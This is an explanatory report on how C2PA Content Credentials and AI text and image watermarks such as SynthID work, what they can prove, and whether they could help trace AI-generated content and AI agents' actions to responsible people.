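# Content Credentials and watermarking as precedents for holding AI outputs and AI agents to account

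## What would it take to hold someone accountable for what an AI made?

Content Credentials and watermarks both mark digital content so that people can later find out where it came from. A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file under a standard maintained by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A watermark is a pattern in the picture, sound or text itself that is too faint for people to notice but that software with the right key can detect. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a widely used family of watermarks. Companies built these tools partly to protect real news photographs and partly to flag AI-generated content, and several governments have since written laws that require one or the other.

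People cannot reliably identify AI-generated images by eye. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study whose participants correctly identified them 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hope is that watermarks and Content Credentials will identify fakes more reliably and let investigators trace them, so that whoever used a fake to cheat or defame somebody will be held accountable.

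People now have the same hope for AI agents, systems that use a model to choose and carry out actions such as sending messages, calling online services or running code. When an agent does damage, there may be no picture to examine, but the victim still wants to know whose agent it was. Content marking is the closest thing to a precedent for that problem.

### Provenance, authenticity, attribution, accountability

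Provenance is the record of what made a piece of content, when it was made, and how it changed afterwards. Content is authentic if it comes from its claimed source. Attribution means linking an output or an action to the model, account or person behind it.

Accountability requires more than any of these. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026) defines it in terms of who authorized, approved or published the content, and under what governance. That works for a company auditing its own press office, but it leaves out what happens next, which is most of what matters to the person harmed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written jointly with its British counterpart, tells organizations to plan for redress as well, using libel, copyright and trademark laws to get false information corrected. A fuller definition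 of accountability is attribution that reaches someone whom others can require to explain the harm, stop it or put it right.

A photograph from Gaza shows how much these ideas can differ. On July 26, 2025, Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl trying to get food at a community kitchen. Social media users then claimed the picture dated from 2014 and showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State. Greece Fact Check's *This Photo Was Taken in Gaza in 2025, Not Iraq in 2014* (2025) established the picture's true origin, starting with a reverse image search.

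The photograph is authentic and its provenance is sound, since we know that Hana took it, and when and where. It still misled people because the lie was in the caption, and nothing in the picture identifies the people who wrote the caption.

A signed record would have helped only somewhat. If the file had carried a valid Content Credential that included the date, a reader who opened the record would have seen "2025" and dismissed the caption. A reader who saw only that the signature was valid would have known the photograph was genuine but not that its caption was false. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency NIST, warns that content can look legitimate by every technical measure and still mislead when someone takes it out of context.

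In a similar case the following month, this time an AI wrote the false caption. Digital Journal reported that users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a photo of a nine-year-old girl, Mariam Dawwas, in her mother's arms, taken in Gaza City on August 2, 2025. Grok replied that it showed a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. The answer spread widely. Although it was easy to attribute to Grok, people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the genuine photo, of peddling disinformation.

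### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Four pieces of cryptography sit underneath most of what follows.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so a matching hash is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file.

A key is a long number that cryptographic software needs in order to sign something or check a signature. Signing keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check a signature.

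Software makes a digital signature by combining a file's hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key made the signature and that the file has not changed since.

A certificate is a statement by a trusted third party, called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. Without it, someone checking the file would know that some key had signed it, but not whose.

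Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate to confirm that a banking site belongs to the bank. The method is old and works well, but people routinely expect a signature to guarantee that a statement is accurate, which it cannot do. NIST compares signing to notarization, which shows that the signer vouched for the information at a particular time, though the signer may have been wrong. According to C2PA (2025), checking a Content Credential establishes that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known list of trusted parties. The standard does not try to determine whether the record is true.

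### Three ways of tracing content, and one way of guessing

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), sorts methods for tracing images, audio and video into three groups.

One method is signed metadata, which Content Credentials use. Metadata is information about a file that travels with it, such as the camera model or the date. Photographers have used it for decades in formats like Exif, but anybody can edit an Exif field. C2PA adds a signature that covers a block of statements (a "manifest") and no longer verifies if someone alters the statements or the content. Signed metadata can hold a long and detailed history, but it is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

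Watermarks put the information into the content itself. One program makes slight changes to the pixels or the sound, and another recovers the pattern later, often even after resizing or compression. The pattern can hold only a little data, and detection is probabilistic, so a detector can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. Official bodies disagree on whether watermarking counts as provenance. NIST classifies it as provenance tracking, while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says it is not a provenance mechanism. A watermark that signals only that a certain company's tool was involved reveals little about the content's history. If the watermark holds an identifier, a checker can use it to look up a fuller record stored elsewhere.

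Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. A company stores a hash of the content in a database and checks new files against it. A "soft" hash is useful here because it stays roughly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. Platforms already use fingerprints to find copyrighted video and known child abuse images. The weaknesses are cost and accidental matches between different pictures, and Young and colleagues want a human to review any match that matters.

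Guidance from the US National Security Agency and Australian, Canadian and British agencies (NSA, 2025) describes a way to combine these methods, called "Durable Content Credentials", which backs up the signed metadata with a watermark and a fingerprint. If the metadata disappears, a checker can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to find a stored copy of it.

Unlike the three tracing methods, AI-detection software doesn't need anyone to have signed the file, altered it or saved its fingerprint in advance. It looks for traces that generation tends to leave, such as odd regularities in the pixels or shadows that do not match the light. That makes it the only one of these tools with much to offer when the maker of a fake took care to leave no mark.

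Detection software can only estimate whether AI made something, and its accuracy varies widely. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of Microsoft's detectors at around 95% for known generators when nobody is trying to fool the software, though they describe that figure as speculation. Off-the-shelf image detectors did much worse in research they cite, with precision below 70% on hard test sets. Deliberate attacks have pushed the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch below 30%. Defences can help. In Microsoft's experiments, retraining a detector on adversarial images cut the success rate of one class of attack from 41% to 2%. But detectors have to be updated as new generators appear.

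Young and colleagues also describe a paradox that applies to every tool in this field and that I think deserves more attention. The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and so the more damage its remaining mistakes do. Detectors also have a more basic limit for accountability. Even a perfect one would establish that a picture is synthetic, and perhaps which model made it, but would not identify any person.

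### Where the marks came from

The effort began with creators and newsrooms. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) announced that Adobe, The New York Times Company and Twitter planned to develop an industry standard for attributing digital content. Microsoft and the BBC were leading a similar project for news, called Project Origin. The two groups merged their technical work on February 22, 2021, when Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA. The press release, C2PA (2021), is mostly about disinformation and online fraud, and mentions AI only once, in a quotation from Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

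Arm, a founder of the C2PA, opens *New C2PA Standards Group to Fight Disinformation* with a viral picture of an ice-covered ship labelled as the "USS Al Gore Global Warming Research Vessel". Sylvester (2021), in *Does This Image Show The ‘USS Al Gore Global Warming Research Vessel’*, found no record of any such vessel and reported that the photo had links to a 2005 ice storm in Switzerland. Here too, a false label was attached to what seems to have been a real photograph. Arm also makes clear that the coalition would not judge how reliable any content or publisher was. So the founders knew from the start that they were building a record of where content came from, and that others would have to deal with false claims about it.

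In 2023, generative AI shifted the emphasis toward identifying AI-generated content. In July, seven AI companies, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop mechanisms such as watermarking to show people when content was AI-generated. In August, Google DeepMind launched SynthID, a watermarking tool that at first covered only images from Google's own generator.

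This was a bigger shift than it may look, because the industry now expected tools designed for willing users to work on unwilling ones as well. A news agency that signs its photographs wants the mark to be there and will make some effort to keep it, while a fraudster with an image generator wants no mark at all.

### Six conditions for a mark that supports accountability

For a mark (a Content Credential or a watermark) to help hold somebody accountable, six things have to be true.

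1. Someone attaches it at the source, when the camera takes the picture or the model produces the output. A record that someone adds afterwards is only as good as that person's word, and Young and colleagues list false statements in retroactive credentials among the known weaknesses.

2. It survives. People crop, compress and screenshot files all the time, and NIST notes that social media platforms often strip metadata, sometimes for the respectable reason that it protects users' privacy.

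3. Nobody can forge it. A forged mark is worse than a missing one, because it sends investigators after an innocent party. NIST gives the example of abuse images falsely attributed to a company's model.

4. It covers people who would rather not be marked. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this hard. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a user can run and alter a strong model at home with no cloud account and no record on any company's servers.

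5. Someone checks it and can act on the result. In Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the British fact-checkers reported a SynthID watermark in a picture that people were passing off as a march on May 16, 2026. They could then publish a correction. A platform could have gone further and taken the post down.

6. It leads to a responsible person. The watermark in that crowd picture showed that someone had used Google's AI tools to make or edit it. Who that was, and who first attached the false description, the watermark could not settle.

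How much each condition matters depends on the purpose. A broadcaster that only wants to prove its footage is its own doesn't need the fourth condition, because it uses the scheme willingly. Anyone trying to catch a fraudster does need it, and this is where I expect most schemes to fail.

The conditions also conflict. Checking is easiest when the detector is public, but a public detector lets forgers test their forgeries against it. Reaching a responsible person is easiest when the mark contains a name, but NIST warns that leaked provenance data could, in extreme cases, enable human rights abuses. A photographer working under a dictatorship has good reasons to want condition six to fail. No design will satisfy all six conditions completely, so the practical question is which ones a given scheme gives up and who is worse off as a result.

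The six conditions apply to AI agents as well as pictures. If an agent empties a bank account, for example, a log entry or signed request takes the place of the mark. This report tests content marks against the conditions first because they have been used and attacked for years, and then tests the tracing of AI agents.

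## How do Content Credentials work, and what do they prove?

Cameras, image generators and photo editors all build Content Credentials in much the same way. The software writes statements about the file, gathers them into a list, signs the list and puts the result into the file. C2PA calls this software a claim generator, and the software that later checks the result a validator. Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification gives the details (C2PA, 2026).

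### Assertions, claim, signature, manifest

C2PA calls a single statement an "assertion". An assertion might give the camera model, list edits, or hold a thumbnail of the picture. As of September 2025, C2PA had defined 20 standard assertions, and companies can add their own. A standard manifest needs at least two: a list of actions, such as "created" or "opened", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file.

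The claim generator then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each and names the software that made the list. It signs the claim with the signer's private key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up one manifest.

Signing the claim also protects the assertions and the picture, because the claim contains hashes of the assertions, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the picture. If someone alters the claim, an assertion or the picture, a hash or the signature stops matching.

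The claim also separates "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as text that a person typed in. The signature covers gathered assertions too, but the signer doesn't vouch for them. For example, a photo's Exif field may contain a GPS position, and the hash may cover that field, so nobody can change it unnoticed. But the signer takes no responsibility for the position unless the software also copies it into a created assertion. Anyone who wants to hold a signer responsible for an assertion needs to know which kind it is, and a short summary on a web page could easily leave that out.

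### Linking an edited file to its source

When an editing program opens a file that already has a manifest, it treats the earlier file as an "ingredient" of the new one. It copies the old manifest into the new file, then adds and signs a new manifest containing an assertion that points to the old one. The newest manifest is called the "active" manifest.

Ingredients come in three types. A parent is the file that someone edited, a component is something placed inside a larger work (such as a clip in a longer video), and an input is something used to make the file, such as the prompt for an AI generator. A validator can follow the links back from one manifest to the next. If it reaches a parent or component with no manifest, it reports that the provenance is unknown.

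Editing software may also remove an assertion from an ingredient's manifest, which C2PA calls redaction. A newsroom could use this to delete the location of a photographer at risk. The new claim must record which kind of assertion was removed, and the software must not remove the list of actions or the hash of the content.

### Tying the record to the file

A hard binding is a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. The manifest contains this hash and is itself stored in the file, so inserting the manifest would change the hash.

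The solution is to leave part of the file, called an exclusion range, out of the calculation. In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data, and its exact size depends on a signature that doesn't exist yet. The software therefore reserves space, hashes everything outside it, and then fills in the manifest. A validator skips the same range when it repeats the calculation, and must reject the manifest if that range contains anything other than the manifest and its padding.

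Signers can exclude other parts of the file too. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), the simplest kind of hard binding has let them leave out older metadata sections such as Exif, although C2PA recommends covering those where possible. If a signer leaves them out, someone could change a date or caption there without breaking the hash. The validator would report the extra exclusion as information, not as a failure. "Unchanged" therefore refers only to the covered bytes.

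For long videos, the signer can hash the file in pieces, so a player can check each piece as it arrives. Version 2.3 extended Content Credentials to live video.

Hard bindings are designed to break when the content changes, so even resizing a picture breaks them. A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint that depends on how the content looks or sounds, so it can survive resizing or compression. If the signer has also stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository, someone who finds a copy of the picture without its metadata can use the soft binding to find the manifest. The "Durable Content Credentials" that the NSA and its partners recommend rely on this lookup.

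However, a manifest recovered in this way is weaker evidence than an embedded one, because a resized picture can't match the original's hash. C2PA acknowledges that when a hash doesn't match, the validator can't determine whether someone changed the file or the search found the wrong manifest. For this reason, C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. Young and colleagues still count recovery through a watermark as a high-confidence method if the recovered manifest is valid and was signed in a secure environment, but they would reserve fingerprints for manual forensic work.

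### Timestamps and trust lists

Signing certificates expire, and authorities sometimes revoke them, for instance after someone steals the key. A validator therefore needs to know whether the signature was made before then. The claim generator can ask a time-stamping authority, an independent online service, to confirm that the signature existed at a particular time. The validator then judges the certificate as of that time, so the manifest can stay valid indefinitely. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. A camera that was offline when it signed can have a timestamp added later, as long as its certificate hasn't expired.

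A timestamp proves only that the signed file existed by a given time. If Hana's photograph from Gaza had carried one from July 2025, it couldn't have refuted the claim that the picture dated from 2014, since anyone can sign an old picture. Proof of the capture date would have depended on the camera's own record, and therefore on how much people trust the camera's maker.

Trust lists help a validator decide which signers to accept. C2PA keeps a list of certificate authorities that may issue signing certificates and a separate list for time-stamping authorities. Validators must use C2PA's list of signing authorities but can add others. A user can also keep a private "address book" of individual signers they trust, such as a local newspaper.

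In January 2024, C2PA version 2.0 introduced a list of signing authorities, covering certificates for hardware and software, and removed the fields that identified people. The signer on a Content Credential is now usually a product, such as a camera or an image generator, which doesn't settle whether investigators can trace the content to a person.

### What a validator checks

A validator works through the format, the assertions, the signature, the timestamp, the certificate and the hash of the content, and returns a code for each result. C2PA then defines three states for a manifest:

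- Well-Formed: the manifest follows the rules of the format.
- Valid: it is also unaltered since signing, and the certificate was in date and not revoked.
- Trusted: the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on a trust list.

The file itself counts as valid only if its active manifest is at least Valid and the covered bytes still match the hash.

Anyone can create a certificate for themselves, so a "Valid" manifest from a signer who isn't on a trust list shows only that the holder of some key signed it. The specification is slightly inconsistent about this. Its definition of Valid does not mention trust lists, but its step-by-step procedure requires validators to reject a claim from an unlisted signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), written for organizations choosing products, follows the definition, so a checking site may describe a file as Valid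 even when its signer is unlisted.

### One image, three stages

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street. The generator records that it created the image with AI, adds a thumbnail, hashes the file, signs the claim and obtains a timestamp. If the user uploads the picture to a checking site, the validator finds that the hash matches, the signature verifies and the signer is on the trust list. The site marks the manifest as Trusted and shows the signer, the date, the tool and that the picture is AI-generated.

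The user then crops the picture in an editor that supports Content Credentials. The editor checks the generator's manifest, records the result, and writes a new manifest with the actions "opened" and "cropped". The validator compares the cropped picture with the hash in the editor's manifest, and again everything matches. A viewer sees the editor as the latest signer, the crop as an edit, and the AI generator as the source.

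At this stage, the validator can still verify the generator's signature and statements, but it can't recompute the generator's hash because the uncropped picture is gone. Anyone who wants to know whether the editor started with the generator's exact file has to rely on the editor's record of its own check.

Finally, a program that doesn't support C2PA changes one byte of the image data. The validator computes a different hash, reports a mismatch and rejects the manifest. Both signatures still verify because neither claim has changed, but the claims no longer describe this file.

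C2PA advises display software not to show information from a file that fails validation. Software that shows it anyway must warn viewers that the file is not valid and that they should not attribute the information to the signer. As a result, viewers may no longer see that AI made the picture. The validator also cannot determine who changed the byte, or whether the change was a forgery or a software bug.

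The result depends on where in the file the changed byte sits:

| Location of the changed byte | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Image data | The content hash doesn't match, and the validator rejects the manifest |
| An assertion in the active manifest | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and the validator rejects the claim |
| The active manifest's claim | The signature doesn't verify, and the validator rejects the claim |
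| A metadata field that the signer left out of the hash | The file passes, with a note that the hash has extra exclusions |

If someone deletes the manifests altogether, the validator has nothing to reject, and the site shows "No Content Credentials found", the same message it shows for a file that never had any. The design therefore reveals tampering but not removal, so a careless edit can look more suspicious than a complete deletion. C2PA advises readers to treat files with missing credentials cautiously. That is reasonable for an organization that signs everything it publishes, but it is hard to apply generally because uploading a file can remove its metadata. Young and colleagues worry that people will dismiss authentic pictures because they have no credentials.

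### What a valid credential proves

In the best case, a file has a Trusted manifest, a matching hash and a trusted timestamp. Together these show that someone using the named signer's key signed the manifest's statements no later than the given time, and that the covered bytes have not changed since. This is useful for accountability because a forger can't alter a broadcaster's footage and keep the broadcaster's signature valid. A company whose product signed a false statement will also struggle to deny that the statement came from its product, unless it can show that someone stole or misused the key.

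Content Credentials don't show that the statements they contain are true. A generator could sign a false description of its output as a photograph just as easily as a correct description. They also don't show that a scene is real, since a camera can accurately record a staged event. As Young and colleagues put it, how far to trust the content depends on how far you trust the signer.

The history may also have gaps. C2PA accepts that someone may edit a file without updating its record and that another tool may attach a new credential later. It holds that people can still trust such a file based on who signed it last. This makes sense if the signer is a picture agency that checked the image first, but much less if it is an app that signs whatever its users open. Version 2.3 recommends, but doesn't require, that software declare whether its list of actions is complete, which would help readers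 tell a full history from a partial one.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper on forgery-related weaknesses in the C2PA specification, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

### Who vets the signers

Because so much depends on the signer, C2PA began a conformance programme in 2025. Its deployment guidance dates the launch to June 4, but its announcement of version 2.3 dates it to "late 2025" (C2PA, 2026). The programme covers products that create or check credentials and the certificate authorities that issue signing certificates. Companies sign a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that they meet the requirements, and C2PA then adds them or their products to a public list.

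By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Companies outside the programme can still build C2PA tools and declare for themselves that they follow the specification, though C2PA warns that other products may not always read their output.

The programme also assigns security levels. When a device or piece of software requests a certificate, a certificate authority checks the product's design and the state of that particular device or software, then records the level in the certificate. The level reflects how well the product protects its signing key, among other things, but not whether its statements are accurate. C2PA described these levels in September 2025, and Young and colleagues write that the programme has defined and enforced them since version 2.3.

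The levels matter most for cameras and other devices that sign offline. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner controls the hardware. They recommend secure enclaves, protected parts of a chip that keep keys away from the rest of the device. They also want checking tools to show users the difference between high and low levels. The "Trusted" state alone doesn't show this difference, because it requires only that the certificate lead back to a listed authority.

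The specification has changed quickly since version 1.0 appeared in December 2021. Version 2.1, in September 2024, introduced the current definitions of Valid and Trusted and fixed all the security vulnerabilities publicly disclosed by then. The current version is 2.4, according to C2PA's July 2026 guidance. A validator has to support only one version and may ignore parts of a manifest that it doesn't recognize, so two compliant validators could report different things about the same file.

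### Plain text

Young and colleagues note that signed metadata works for text only in limited settings, such as PDFs and Office documents, whose formats have room for it. A paragraph copied from a chatbot into an email has nowhere to store the metadata.

Version 2.3 of the specification added a method for embedding the manifest in plain text as invisible Unicode characters. The validator finds these characters, sets them aside, converts the remaining text to a standard form and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. However, another part of the specification still gives a ".txt" file as an example of a format that may not allow embedding.

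The method suits text that people share whole, such as a press release. It works much less well for text that people quote, shorten or correct, because fixing a single typo breaks the hash. If someone copies only part of the text, the validator must reject the manifest, though C2PA asks it to report, where it can, that the passage looks like a fragment of a longer signed text. If someone retypes the text, the new copy won't contain the hidden characters.

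## How does a watermark work, and what does it prove?

A text watermark survives retyping because it lies in the choice of words. The software changes how a language model picks each one.

### How a language model picks its next word

Language models write one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's GPT models had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in 2022. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token. Ordinary software then picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

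How much the random pick matters depends on the sentence. In Raschka's example in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, the prompt "the capital of Germany is" gives "Berlin" a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 draws produce it 9,997 times. But if a sentence begins "The weather today is cold and", the words "gray" and "overcast" are about equally likely, so the random pick determines which one appears. The effect also depends on a setting called temperature. At zero the software always takes the likeliest token, and higher settings make the other tokens more likely to be picked.

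Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed. The numbers look random, but anyone who knows the seed and the formula can reproduce them.

### Replacing chance with a secret key

The idea of marking text this way goes back to 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a tool he had been working on at OpenAI. The model's probabilities stay the same, but the software chooses each token using "random" numbers computed from a secret key and the few tokens before it. Readers can't tell the difference without the key, but someone who has it can recompute the numbers for any text and check whether the words follow them.

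Unlike Content Credentials, which use a pair of keys, this kind of watermark uses a single secret key. Anyone who holds the key can both detect the mark and write text that carries it, so a company has good reason not to publish the key.

When several tokens are equally likely, the software uses a key to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each and picks the token with the highest number. Raschka's weather passage has seven places where either of two words would do, which makes 128 possible versions. If the key decided all seven choices, a passage written without it would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all of them. A few more such choices would make an accidental match very unlikely.

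Usually the probabilities aren't equal, and the software has to take them into account. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the formula. For each token, the software raises the keyed number *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest result. Suppose one token has a probability of 90% and a keyed number of 0.5, and another has a probability of 10% and a keyed number of 0.9. The results are 0.46 and 0.35, so the software picks the more likely token despite its lower keyed number. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark.

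The detector checks a text by adding up −ln(1 − *r*) for each of its tokens. This averages 1 per token in unmarked text. In watermarked text, it averages 1.5 when the software had two equally likely tokens to pick from, and 1 when only one token was possible, so that token provides no evidence.

Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal in a prototype built by Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer. He also considered a simpler alternative, storing everything the model writes and searching the archive later. He worried about users' privacy, and about text so predictable that anyone might have written it, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. Still, he conceded that high-stakes cases involving law enforcement might require such a database. This matters for accountability because a stored record can include the account that made the request, while his watermark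 shows only that the text came from GPT.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The drawback of Aaronson's scheme for a chatbot is that the same prompt always produces the same answer, because the key and the preceding words fix every choice. Google DeepMind's text watermark, SynthID-Text, keeps some real randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a knockout tournament between possible next tokens.

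The software combines the key with the last four tokens to make a seed. For each round of the tournament, which Dathathri and colleagues call a layer, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a separate score of 0 or 1, as unpredictable as a coin flip to anyone without the key. The software then draws candidates from the model's probabilities and may draw the same token more than once. It pairs the candidates at random, and the token with the higher score in each pair goes through, with ties settled by chance. In a three-layer tournament, eight candidates become four, then two, then one, which becomes the next token.

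Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a formula that avoids this in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. In each layer, the software multiplies a token's probability by 1 + *g* − *q*, where *g* is the token's score and *q* is the combined probability of all tokens that scored 1. This raises the probability of tokens that scored 1 and lowers the rest. Both *g* and *q* average one half over all keys, so the multiplier averages 1 and the watermark favours no token in the long run.

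To detect the mark, software recomputes the scores and averages them over all the tokens and layers. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model, so checking takes little compute.

### A worked example with one layer

In a single-layer tournament, the software draws two candidate tokens, and the one with the higher score becomes the next token. Let *c* be the chance that both draws produce the same token.

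If the candidates are the same, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner's score averages 1/2. If they differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its score averages 3/4. The overall average is therefore

*c* × 1/2 + (1 − *c*) × 3/4 = 3/4 − *c*/4,

compared with 1/2 for unmarked text.

A longer text makes this difference easier to tell from luck. Statisticians measure it with a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the result and what unmarked text would give on average. For a text of *T* tokens, the expected z-score here is √*T* × (1 − *c*)/2. With a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should pass only about three times in 100,000, the length needed is

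*T* = 64/(1 − *c*)².

The values of *c* below are illustrative, not measurements of any model.

| Kind of text | *c* | Average score | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with a free choice between two equally likely words | 0.5 | 0.625 | 256 |
| Near-fixed code, with one token about 97% likely | 0.95 | 0.5125 | 25,600 |

A watermark is weaker when the model has less freedom in choosing tokens. The code leaves a tenth as much freedom as the prose, so detecting the watermark takes a hundred times as many tokens. If *c* were 1, no length would be enough.

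These lengths are also somewhat optimistic, because they only bring the average marked text up to the threshold, and about half would fall short. To catch nearly all marked prose with *c* = 0.5, the one-layer detector would need closer to 600 tokens.

More layers help because each token provides several scores instead of one. But each added layer helps less, because the earlier layers leave less randomness in the choice of token. With two equally likely tokens, the average score is 0.625 in the first layer and about 0.609 in the second. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline affects every watermark that stacks layers without distorting the model's probabilities.

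Fernandez and colleagues found that a watermark can be very hard to detect in code. They had open-weight models from Meta's Llama family rewrite 1,138 short programming solutions with Aaronson's watermark switched on, then tested whether the programs still worked. They set the detector to wrongly flag one unmarked program in a thousand. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, kept at least 90% of the programs working, but the detector found almost none of them at any of the three temperatures tried. With an 8-billion-parameter model at a high temperature, the detector found 29% of the working programs, but only 71% of that model's programs still worked, down from 92% at a lower temperature. Detection was difficult partly because the programs were short, averaging between 80 and 180 tokens.

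The weak result for the largest model is a concern because advances that make AI writing harder to recognize may also make it harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues also note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, which leaves less room to embed a watermark.

### Whether the watermark harms the writing

Google tested SynthID-Text on real users before adopting it. It sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both slightly in the watermark's favour but well within chance. Most users probably never rate a response, so this test could miss a small loss in quality. In a smaller study, people compared marked and unmarked answers to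 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other measures.

The watermark made responses to the same prompt less varied and added 0.57% to the time one of Google's smaller models took to generate a token. Google could have chosen a stronger version, with more than two candidates in each match, but that version lowers the quality of the text in exchange for easier detection.

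Researchers disagree about which scheme is easiest to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text beat Aaronson's method on texts of the same length, especially when the model had little freedom in its choice of words. Fernandez and colleagues found the opposite when they had a model rewrite passages of Dickens. Their setting differed because software that rewrites a document once has little need for varied answers.

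### Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings from their defaults.

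Anthropic's account of the mark's weaknesses matches the arithmetic above. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection. Factual writing also offers fewer choices, since only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". After "2 + 2 =", nearly every candidate in the tournament would be "4", so "4" wins whatever its score. Code often has to be exact too, and Anthropic expects the mark to appear mostly where the wording is arbitrary, such as in programmers' comments. Code and commands are much of what AI agents produce, so a text watermark is least useful for the output that an investigator might most want to identify.

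When Claude proofreads a person's draft, nearly all the words remain the person's, and the few corrections may be too little to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that communications staff who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could get them marked as AI-made. Anthropic's explanation suggests that this is unlikely for light corrections but a real prospect for translation, where Claude chooses every word and the text will carry a mark even though a person wrote the original.

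A watermark may be weaker in a translation than in an essay of the same length, because the original text limits the choice of words. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) notes that most research has tested open-ended writing, where watermarks work very well, and neglected translation and summarizing.

Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, the organization or the conversation. *MirrorMark* (2026) classes SynthID-Text as a "zero-bit" watermark, which can be present or absent but holds no message. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested a version of SynthID-Text that hides messages of 16, 32 or 64 bits and found that it needed many more layers than the original, with the best results at around 100. The message and the signal that a watermark is present have to share the same limited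 supply of free choices.

### Watermarks in images

Google's image watermark works on the finished picture, not on the generator's choices. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark to a picture and a decoder that scores how likely any picture is to contain the mark.

Google DeepMind trained the networks to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones while limiting how visibly the encoder could change a picture. It also made random edits to the pictures before they reached the decoder, so the networks had to learn a pattern that the decoder could still detect afterward.

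Because the encoder needs only a picture, one system can mark the output of every image generator Google has now or builds later. By 2025, it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. But the encoder always alters the picture, whereas SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. To check the damage, the developers compared marked and original pictures side by side, aiming for a mark so faint that they could guess which was which little better than chance.

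Some images, like code that must be exact, leave little room for a watermark. Gowal and colleagues list logos in a few flat colours, sparse drawings and black-and-white images among the hard cases. A watermark in these images is easier to see or easier to lose, and they suggest that a company may do better not to mark nearly uniform images.

Unlike the text version, SynthID-Image can also hold a message, called a payload. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel picture. That allows about 10⁴¹ different codes, enough for a company to give a separate one to every model, customer or even picture. Gowal and colleagues use the payload to distinguish between generators and between customers. They treat detecting the mark as a separate problem, so a checker can learn that a picture carries it without reading the message.

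One test of SynthID-O used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edits, such as cropping, rotation and compression. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest versions of those edits, it found 99.98% of the marked pictures, compared with 90.62% for the best of the other watermarks tested. Deliberate attacks are a much harder test than these edits.

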